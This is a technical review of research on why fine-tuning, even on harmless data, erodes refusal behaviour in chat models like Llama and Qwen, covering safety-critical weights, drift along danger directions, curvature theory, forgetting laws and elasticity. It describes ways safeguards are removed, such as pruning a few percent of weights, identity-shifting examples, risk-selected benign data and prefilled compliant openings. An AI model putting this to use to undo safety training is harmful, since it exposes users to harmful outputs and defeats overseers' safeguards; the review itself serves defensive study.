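A rough calculation suggests that distance alone can't explain the loss of safety behaviour. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on selected harmless examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and after five steps it answered about half of the harmful requests. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so hardly any weight can have moved by more than about 0.00025. That is roughly 1% of a typical weight, if a typical weight has a size of about 0.02. Yet Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused the virus request with 25% noise in one direction.

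A random change to a model's weights moves it very little along any small, fixed set of directions, because weight space has so many dimensions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a random change falls within a small set of sensitive directions. With n weights and d sensitive directions, the expected share of the squared length is d/n. For 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in 70 million, or about 1/8,400 of the length. Random noise would have to be about 8,400 times as long as an update aimed straight at those directions to move the model equally far along them.

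Random noise therefore measures the width of the basin in typical directions, but fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a typical direction. Similarly, Peng and colleagues plotted their checkpoints along the line from the starting weights to the final weights because a training path hardly shows up along a random direction. Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of small early steps and weight averaging by distance from the basin's centre, but both could also change the path a run takes.

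### The weights that refusals depend on

If direction matters, some weights may be more important for safety than others. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for them in two Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much the loss L would change if a weight were set to zero:

I(W_ij) = average of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|.

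They calculated this score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the ordinary instructions. Removing these safety-critical weights, fewer than 3% of the total, brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7B model.

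The subtraction was essential because a model needs many of the same weights to refuse a request and to understand it. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those the model also used to follow ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

It would be natural to protect a model by freezing its safety-critical weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on small samples of Alpaca, and measured these attack success rates:

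| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the model was trained on just ten examples and a large share of the network was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training builds new pathways around the frozen weights. Training may not even need new pathways, because with two thirds of the weights frozen, more than 2 billion can still change, and any of them might make a compliant answer more probable. A refusal can depend on a particular set of weights even if changes to other weights can override it.

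Other work suggests that training may have no separate safety direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which harmful and helpful training move the weights, and found strong overlap. The paper describes them as a general "learning subspace", so a filter that blocks the harmful part of an update also blocks learning. This is compatible with the 3% result, which concerns weights whose removal damages refusals, not the directions in which training moves them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats the two as entangled in the ordinary weights and tries to separate them by changing the coordinates used for fine-tuning.

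### Drift along a danger direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed direction through entire training runs. They first made a deliberately harmful version of each model by training it on 3,000 unsafe examples, and a safer version by training it with DPO on safety comparisons. If θ₀ is the original model, the two reference directions are

V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀ and V_safety = θ_aligned − θ₀.

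At step t of an ordinary run, the projection onto a direction V is

p(t) = ⟨θ_t − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖.

The projection measures only movement along V. If a model with two weights has moved by (3, 4) and V points along the first weight, the total drift is 5 but the projection is 3.

They then trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, using LoRA with a low learning rate for ten epochs (about 6,250 steps). A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The projection onto the danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Drift along these directions then slowed, but the safety score fell from 4 to below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

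In the first phase, the model lost about one point of safety for every six units of drift. Separate runs on Alpaca suggest a much steeper loss at larger drift. As the data increased from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final projection rose from about 8 to 12 and the final score fell from 3.8 to −0.3, a loss of about one point per unit. Wang and colleagues see this as support for the safety basin, since the model tolerates moderate drift and then fails. Llama 2 showed the same two phases on both data sets. Llama 3.1 showed them on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca.

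The collapse may have been more gradual than it appears. The models always gave their most likely answer, as in the earlier temperature-zero example, which could make a steady decline look sudden. Sampling several answers per prompt would show how much of the second phase remains without this effect.

Adding the danger directions to the original weights lowered the safety score in all three models, which is good evidence that these directions are harmful. It is less clear that movement along them explains the damage from Dolly. The danger directions and the Dolly run both came from supervised training on questions and answers, whereas the safety direction came from DPO, so the shared movement could partly be whatever supervised training does to a model regardless of content. Projecting the Dolly run onto a direction from another harmless data set would test this. The overlap reported in *Safety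 Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives reason to expect a substantial projection there too.

The better evidence that direction matters comes from individual training examples. Wang and colleagues scored each example by how much a single update on it points along the danger direction rather than the safety direction. They ranked the examples in Dolly by this score and trained Qwen3 8B on five groups of 1,000. The attack success rates, from the highest-risk group to the lowest, were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The score predicted the order of the groups' attack success rates correctly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, data set and danger direction.

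Scores calculated on Qwen also ranked the groups correctly for Llama 3.1, whose ASR ranged from 79.6% down to 28.0%. A direction in one model's weights has no meaning in another's, so the scores must reflect something about the examples. However, the method works only from certain starting checkpoints, and the researchers sometimes rejected the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores didn't predict the damage consistently. They chose checkpoints by their results, so a developer should expect a lower success rate than 10 out of 12 on new data.

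### How a path can bend towards danger

Training on a harmless data set might at first push the weights in a direction that barely affects refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that the weights can still end up moving in a sensitive direction because the gradient changes as the model learns.

A model with two weights shows how. Suppose x affects only the new task, y affects only refusals, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

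L = −x + cxy.

The gradient is (−1 + cy, cx). At the start it equals (−1, 0), so training pushes on x and leaves y alone. After a short time t, x has grown to about t, so the gradient on y is now about ct and y has moved by about −ct²/2. If moving y costs refusals ½λy², the loss of refusal is

½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8.

The data never changed. Learning the task created the push on y.

The general argument begins with a measure of safety, u(θ), the average log-probability that the model gives to the desired answers, such as refusals. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model θ* is already optimal, meaning that its answers follow the ideal distribution exactly. The slope of u is then zero at the start, and the fall in u equals the KL divergence between the old and new answers. For a small move Δθ, this is approximately

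Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of s·sᵀ, where s = ∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is large if a small step along v changes the answers a lot. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions.

Let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions, and let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. The *alignment instability condition* requires the following:

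1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first update nearly misses the sensitive directions, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

Coupling is the part that bends the path. If training takes very small steps, the weights move with velocity −g. Their acceleration is the rate at which that velocity changes along the path, which works out as (∇g)g. The position after time t is therefore

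θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + O(t³).

Now apply F^½P, which keeps only the movement in sensitive directions and weights it by sensitivity. The acceleration contributes at least (γ/2)t². The initial velocity contributes at most εt, leaving out a constant that depends on the largest eigenvalue. In the worst case the two pull in opposite directions, so

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³).

The loss is half the square of this distance. Once the t² term dominates, the loss is at least about

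½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

The published result has an extra factor of λ, but the definition of γ already includes the curvature, and the proof ends without that factor.

Under a fourth-power law, doubling the training time t multiplies the loss by 16, so a loss of 0.01 at step 10 becomes 0.16 at step 20. If the first update already overlapped substantially with the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them would grow in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so the same 0.01 would become 0.04.

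The bound can be silent at first. With γ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring the cubic term, it equals

0.01t² − 0.05t,

which is negative until t = 5. It says nothing about the loss before then. If the small initial overlap happens to push the same way as the acceleration, the loss starts out close to a square law and shifts towards a fourth-power law after about t = 5. The measured exponent would then depend on which part of the run someone looks at.

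Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate should also multiply the loss at a given early step by 16. This prediction would be fairly easy to test.

### Weak points in the fourth-power law

Real chat models aren't optimal at the start. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, already answered some harmful requests in *When Safety Routing Breaks* before any fine-tuning. If the slope of u isn't zero, the loss gains another term,

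t · ⟨∇u, g⟩,

which is larger than t⁴ near the start and can have either sign. When it is negative, training makes the model safer at first, as one epoch on self-written Dolly answers did in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

Springer and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix, requiring only that the loss be at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a cubic error for every small move. This still requires a starting model whose safety no small change could improve to first order. If the slope were non-zero, a small step in the right direction would improve safety by an amount proportional to the step, far more than the cubic error allows.

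The expansion is also valid only near the start, where the proof has a gap. The error in the quadratic approximation can be as large as some constant C times t³, and t³ is bigger than t⁴ when t is small. The term γ²t⁴/8 overtakes the error only when

t > 8C/γ².

So the law applies only during a stretch of training that is late enough for the fourth-power term to dominate and early enough for the expansion to hold. No one has shown that real training runs have such a stretch. A sharper argument might remove the cubic error when the initial overlap is exactly zero, since a KL divergence can't be negative.

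The theory also assumes infinitely small steps. Under that assumption, Qi and colleagues' ten-step warm-up would delay everything by only about five steps, yet it prevented most of the damage in their long run on SAMSum. Large individual steps evidently do damage that a smooth path wouldn't.

The theorem doesn't quite imply Springer and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences fail because they consider only the first-order effect of an update. If a developer measures the sensitive directions at the start and removes the part of the gradient that lies along them at every step, the weights never move along those directions, however much the path would otherwise have bent. This defence can fail only if the sensitive directions change during training. The paper treats that case in an appendix, where the fourth-power law holds only if the coupling γ is larger than a constant that reflects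 how fast the directions rotate.

### What the curvature measurements found

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Using 100 safe answers, they found that a few eigenvalues of F were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has, so only the steep decline among those 100 is evidence for the condition.

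They then fine-tuned the models on seven data sets and computed an *overlap score*, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each fine-tuned model from a compressed copy of its weight changes. This score is the quadratic loss without the factor of ½. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to AdvBench from 1 (harmless) to 5. The grades for Llama were as follows.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
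| SAMSum | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for risk | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice than for the ordinary data. The exception was the selected Alpaca set, whose overlap score was similar to that of the harmless sets even though its grade was 3.70. This is a problem for a theory meant to explain why innocuous data breaks safety. The researchers suggest that the compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied.

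With LoRA, the score didn't separate the data sets, although the Llama grades ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F doesn't cover. They also think LoRA may require measuring the coupling directly, which currently takes too much compute.

Where the overlap score works, it supports a role for distance and direction together, but it doesn't test the part of the theory about the path's curvature. The score uses only the finished weight changes, so it would be the same for a straight path and a curved one with the same endpoint. This also means that a developer can't calculate it before training.

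*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured the Fisher matrix before and after erosion in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total on refusals and 27% on science questions, so refusals seem to depend on fewer directions than science answers do. But the sensitive directions were not sharp before erosion, because extra refusal training had lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold across most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, that eigenvalue rose again in the last layer, by a factor of 11.2 in one set of weights, compared with 1.2 on the science questions. Most of the middle layers became flatter still.

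The paper treats this renewed sharpness as the cause of the collapse, but it could also be a symptom. The paper's Fisher matrix is built from gradients on refusing answers. When a model almost always refuses, those gradients are small because there is little left to learn, and they grow when it stops refusing. A hundredfold fall in the matrix corresponds to gradients ten times smaller. Establishing which change came first would require measuring both sharpness and refusals at each of the 25 steps. Either way, an elevenfold change within 25 steps makes it risky to predict the loss from the F of the starting model.

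An intervention gives more direct evidence. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) steers training towards weights where the fine-tuning loss stays low under small changes, which should weaken the coupling. These are the attack success rates in *When Safety Routing Breaks* for the two original chat models:

| Model and data | Ordinary training | ASAM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.3% |
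| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 examples | 63.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 60.3% |

ASAM helped on the short runs, especially for Qwen, but its advantage mostly disappeared on the long ones. It also used smaller batches, and so about twice as many steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Still, if curvature were the main cause of the damage, ASAM should have prevented more of it, because it flattens the loss.

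### Telling an edge from an acceleration

None of these experiments measured the exponent. Springer and colleagues tested safety only at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues followed the path but did not fit a power law.

Asif and Amiri's run on ten harmful examples comes closest to a test of the fourth-power law. In the theory, the loss grows as t⁴ when the distance grows as t². If the log-odds of refusing fall in proportion to that distance, they should fall four times as far in 200 steps as in 100. They fell about twice as far, which fits a direct overlap from the start. But the theory predicts such an overlap for harmful data, and the run probably trained edits to hidden states instead of weights, so it isn't a fair test of the law.

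The Dolly run is a more interesting comparison because its data was harmless. Under the drift bound, movement in sensitive directions should speed up as safety falls, but Wang and colleagues found that the movement slowed while safety collapsed. That looks more like a model crossing the edge of a basin. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a falling learning rate would slow any drift and the danger directions may not be the most sensitive directions of F.

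An ordinary plot of attack success rate (ASR) against training steps can't show whether refusals erode gradually with distance in weight space or hold until the model crosses an edge. In the invented example below, a model starts out refusing 99% of harmful requests. In the first two columns, the log-odds of refusing fall in proportion to distance, and the refusal rate reaches 50% at step 20. In the last column, refusals hold until the model crosses an edge at step 18.

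| Step | ASR, distance grows as t | ASR, distance grows as t² | ASR, basin edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 24% | 12% | 1% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 76% | 93% | 95% |

When checkpoints are saved every ten steps, the accelerating model goes from 1% to 3% to 50%, and few people would confidently distinguish that from an edge.

A better experiment would save checkpoints every step or two and record the log-probability of refusals and the distance moved in the sensitive directions. If the path accelerates, the distance grows as t² and the loss rises smoothly as the square of the distance. If there is an edge, the distance can grow steadily, or even at a slowing rate, while the loss stays flat and then jumps. Plotting the loss against distance instead of steps would show which happened. The experiment would need several seeds,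 because noise could easily hide a loss of 0.01 at step 10.

Researchers could also measure models at closely spaced points on the straight line between the first and last weights of a run. A jump along that line couldn't come from a bend in the training path, so it would be evidence for an edge. Peng and colleagues measured models along such lines, but they searched the models' most likely answers for particular phrases, which can make a gradual change look like a step. Repeating their scan with log-probabilities wouldn't require any new training.

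## Forgetting, and the return to pretraining behaviour

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and the loss of refusals may be an example. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* when it is severe. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, traces the idea to work from 1989 and 1990, in which early networks did far worse on one task after learning a second.

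A *forgetting curve* plots the loss on earlier material against the amount of later training. If L_old(θ) is the average loss on the old material, the forgetting after t steps is

F(t) = L_old(θ_t) − L_old(θ_0).

A rising curve doesn't show whether the model has lost the old behaviour or still has it but no longer uses it, nor what replaces it. On one account, called *elasticity*, a fine-tuned model goes back to behaving as it did after pretraining.

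### Power laws for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers and emails, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and in some runs they mixed in a little pretraining text. They then took the checkpoint that did best on held-out text of the new kind and measured its loss on pretraining text, which fitted the formula

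L_pt = L⁰_pt + A·D^β / [(1 + Bp)·N]^α + E.

L⁰_pt and L_pt are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text.

For scientific papers, α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1,523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens and no pretraining text, the smallest model's loss should rise by

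1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.68.

A rise of 0.68 makes a typical token of pretraining text about half as probable as before. The same calculation for the largest model, and for a mix with 1% pretraining text, gives these rises:

| Model size | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 |

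Larger models forget much less under this law, but they were also pretrained on more text, because the researchers always used about 100 tokens per parameter. The law therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of longer pretraining.

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256 and tracked forgetting over training steps. The measure was how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text, which can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't show. After 200 steps on the OpenOrca instruction set, accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of them.

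Forgetting followed a shifted power law,

L_f = C − c·[(a/P)^α + (b/t)^β]^ρ,

where P is the number of parameters trained, t is the number of steps and the other letters are fitted constants. P depends on the adapter, so this law doesn't describe the effect of model size. For a rank-8 adapter on OpenOrca, the published constants give L_f ≈ 0.74 after 60 steps, 0.82 after 130 and 0.87 after 260. Forgetting slows down, with the 70 steps after step 60 adding more than the next 130.

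Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and concluded that neither early stopping nor a smaller adapter can prevent forgetting. That conclusion is too pessimistic, because a straight line fitted the LoRA runs well (R² of about 0.95 or more) but not a test on other fine-tuning methods and much larger adapters (R² = 0.19). Rofin and colleagues also showed experimentally that the learning rate changes how much a model forgets at the same training loss.

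### No such law for refusals

Neither law describes refusals. Bethune and colleagues used models with no refusal training. Kalajdzievski counted refusals on 50 AdvBench requests, but only to compare finished models. The original model refused 32, the one trained on recent news articles refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. In the published examples, each prompt already contains the start of a compliant answer, which probably explains why even the original model refused so few.

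The news model lost fewer refusals than the OpenOrca model but more accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. A law for one kind of forgetting may therefore predict another poorly. The fit also excludes the first 50 steps, and the model in Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples had lost most of its refusals by step six.

Later work hasn't filled the gap. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) refitted Bethune and colleagues' law for LoRA, again using pretraining loss. It measured refusals separately but didn't fit a curve to them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier laws for attack success, but these relate success to the attacker's effort, such as the number of attempts.

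A law for refusals would have to use something like log-odds, because a refusal rate can't fall below zero. In Asif and Amiri's run on ten harmful examples, the change in log-odds grew roughly as t^0.6, and this curve comes within 15% of every checkpoint. The fit uses only five points from one run, so it illustrates the method but doesn't establish a law.

### Ten examples that bring refusals back

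Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that models often still have the knowledge they appear to have lost. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", which means its ability to apply that knowledge to a task and is unrelated to values. They call forgetting *spurious* when only task alignment has declined.

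Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten identity-shifting examples from the 2023 experiments lowered its safety score on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. Ten epochs of further training on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model had written, brought the score back to about 99%.

The refusals may not have been there all along. Ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch, since even a base model usually stays harmless once its answer starts with "I cannot fulfill". As with the ten-example recovery in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the model might also be refusing ordinary requests.

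Zheng and colleagues have much stronger evidence about factual knowledge. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They pretrained a model on statements about half of them and taught it to answer questions about the same people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

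To test whether the model still had the facts, they retrained each checkpoint on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the last checkpoint. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the model must have kept the facts. The same recovery would be weaker evidence that a model had kept its refusals, because a model can learn from a few examples to refuse requests it has never seen.

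A better test for refusals is whether a second round of safety training takes less time than the first. If nothing remained of the first round, both should take equally long. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models whose alignment had been weakened by other training realigned faster than they had originally aligned. They found this for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. The first round must therefore have left something in the weights, though this could be a general readiness to refuse rather than an intact ability to judge which requests are harmful.

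Zheng and colleagues also looked for ways to prevent the initial drop. Freezing the lower layers while the model learned the new task raised accuracy on the old one from 11% to 44%, which is still far below the original accuracy. No other method that avoided storing old data got above 22%. They report that freezing these layers also helps preserve safety alignment. Wei and colleagues saw little benefit from freezing safety-critical weights, but they left other weights in the same layers free to change, whereas freezing all the lower layers keeps their outputs for a given prompt unchanged.

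### What remains after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, looked for traces of safety training in models that had lost refusals. They measured the loss on individual texts before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, then correlated the two sets of losses. In all three models, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 for harmful content, while for other data it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it.

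The correlations don't establish this, because a correlation is unaffected by any change that shifts the loss on every text equally. If three harmful texts had losses of 7, 8 and 9 per token before training and 2, 3 and 4 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, although their tokens had become about 150 times as probable on average. The actual average loss fell only from 8.54 to 8.09 in one Llama model. But Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.4% harmful responses to 25.5% after LoRA training while its correlation was 0.995, so the correlation doesn't measure the tendency to refuse. It would also help to know the correlation for a model that never had safety training.

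The repair experiment is more informative. Bach and colleagues searched for a small change to the weights that makes harmful text less probable without raising the loss on ordinary text by much. If g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H describes the curvature of the loss on ordinary text, the update points along

Δθ = H⁻¹g.

Dividing by the curvature makes the update small in directions where ordinary abilities are sensitive. The percentages below are harmful responses to AdvBench requests.

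| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The repair preserved most of the improvement on the new task. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 1.9 before fine-tuning. However, the method trains on harmful examples, so like the ten refusals, it may be teaching safety again instead of uncovering safety behaviour that was still there.

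The repair was also incomplete. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a non-refusing answer, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the repaired model 63.0%. The repair restored refusals at the start of an answer, but evidently reversed only about half of the increase in harmful answers when the opening was already non-refusing.

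These results, and the classifier that still recognised harmful answers after 1,000 steps of Alpaca training, make it likely that a good deal survives benign fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' finding of faster realignment is the best evidence that some effect of the safety training itself survives, because a model may have learned to recognise harm in pretraining.

### Elasticity and the spring analogy

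If safety training leaves a trace, it's less obvious why so little further training can override it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the pretraining data being far larger than the alignment data. They call a model *elastic* if a small amount of further training can return it to its pretraining behaviour. Elasticity combines *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound*, an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, which it does faster if the alignment went deeper.

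The theory treats training as compression. A good code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore produce shorter files, and training on several data sets means finding one code that compresses them all.

Ji and colleagues represent each data set as a tree of possible answers, in which every branch has a probability. A model of limited size can store only the top layers of the tree. For several data sets D_i with branch probabilities p_i, the combined tree has

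p = Σ |D_i|·p_i / Σ |D_i|,

so the largest data set has the most influence on the code.

The theorem states that as a small new data set grows, the model's compression of both the pretraining data and the alignment data gets worse, and that it worsens faster for the alignment data by a factor of about the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast.

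Two springs joined end to end behave similarly. The same force F acts on both, and

F = k₁·Δl₁ = k₂·Δl₂,

where k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. If one spring is 100 times as stiff as the other, it stretches a hundredth as far. In the analogy, the amount of data is the stiffness, and the stretch is the change in KL divergence between the model and that data set.

### Joint compression and training in sequence

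The theorem assumes a particular long-tailed distribution of answers, which Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory. A bigger problem is that the theorem has one model compress all three data sets together, whereas in practice a developer finishes pretraining before starting alignment, and a user fine-tunes the model later.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses on the pretraining and alignment data. A jointly trained model minimises |D₁|·L₁ + |D₂|·L₂. At the minimum, a small change in the weights leaves this sum the same to first order, so

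|D₁|·ΔL₁ = −|D₂|·ΔL₂.

The alignment loss therefore changes |D₁|/|D₂| times as much as the pretraining loss. This is the same ratio as in the theorem, although here one loss falls as the other rises. The ratio follows from joint training alone, without any assumption about the distribution.

Suppose the developer trains on D₁ first and then on D₂ alone, until L₂ is close to its minimum. A small change in the weights has almost no first-order effect on L₂ but can still change L₁. The inverse proportion no longer holds, and the pretraining loss may even change more than the alignment loss.

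Joint compression also predicts the wrong starting point. Suppose the combined data contains 9,900 harmful requests with compliant answers and 100 with refusals. Averaging by volume gives a model that refuses 1% of harmful requests. Real chat models have far more pretraining data than safety data, yet they refuse most harmful requests because they were trained on the refusals last.

Elasticity could still be real, because pretraining on more text could leave the weights in a state where alignment is easier to undo. But the theorem doesn't show this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

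### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on three data sets and saved checkpoints one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that returning to earlier behaviour is easier than moving away from it.

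The gaps were often small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the two directions used different target answers. Training loss can't fall below the randomness in the answers, so if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, learning to imitate them would give a lower loss anyway. Subtracting the randomness of each set of answers from its loss would remove this problem.

In the rebound experiments, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples scored higher at first but fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off.

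A model with a higher score has more room to fall, which is also a problem for the claim that better-aligned models become more misaligned. This can explain a steeper fall but not why the models with more positive training finished lower, which makes their lower finish the most interesting result in the paper. The result may not be general. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), models that refused more at the start also kept more of their refusals after training on ten benign examples, which is the opposite pattern. That comparison involved few models and only 50 harmful requests.

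The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Both trends fit elasticity, but they also have simpler explanations. A larger model may learn anything faster, including how to give unsafe answers. Rofin and colleagues found sharper curvature in later pretraining checkpoints, which could explain the TinyLlama result even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour.

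A more basic difficulty is that the negative examples showed the opposite of the behaviour under test. A model trained on unsafe answers would become less safe through ordinary learning, even without a return to pretraining behaviour. The second data set would need to be neutral to separate the two effects.

### A rebound that doesn't involve pretraining

Huang and colleagues' theory predicts a rebound without referring to the pretraining data. In supervised training, each update raises the score of the target token and lowers the scores of other tokens in proportion to the probability the model currently gives them. Part of every update therefore pushes against the model's most likely behaviour.

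Let S be the probability of an aligned answer. Let Q₊ be the sum of squared probabilities among the aligned answers, which is high when the model always uses the same wording, and let Q₋ be the same for the other answers. In the simplest version of the theory, in which each training example affects only identical contexts, the *rebound force* is

−S·Q₊ + (1 − S)·Q₋.

If S = 0.9 and Q₋ = 0.1, the force is −0.44 for a model with two equally likely ways of refusing (Q₊ = 0.5) and −0.08 for a model with ten (Q₊ = 0.1). A model that always refuses in stock phrases should therefore lose its refusals faster. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data. The same effect might also explain why Ji and colleagues' models fell further after more positive training, if the extra examples had narrowed the range of answers.

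The new data adds a second term, the *driving force*, which is positive if the data resembles aligned answers more than unaligned ones. The change in S is proportional to

S(1 − S) × (rebound force + driving force).

The factor S(1 − S) is about 25 times as large when the model refuses 50% of the time as when it refuses 99% of the time. Refusals can therefore decline slowly and then rapidly even if the forces are constant and there is no basin edge or curved path.

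### Back to pretraining or on to the new task?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 benign examples from Dolly. They chose either the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median, or a random set. They then used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model.

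| Model and examples | ASR | KL to pretrained model | KL to chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
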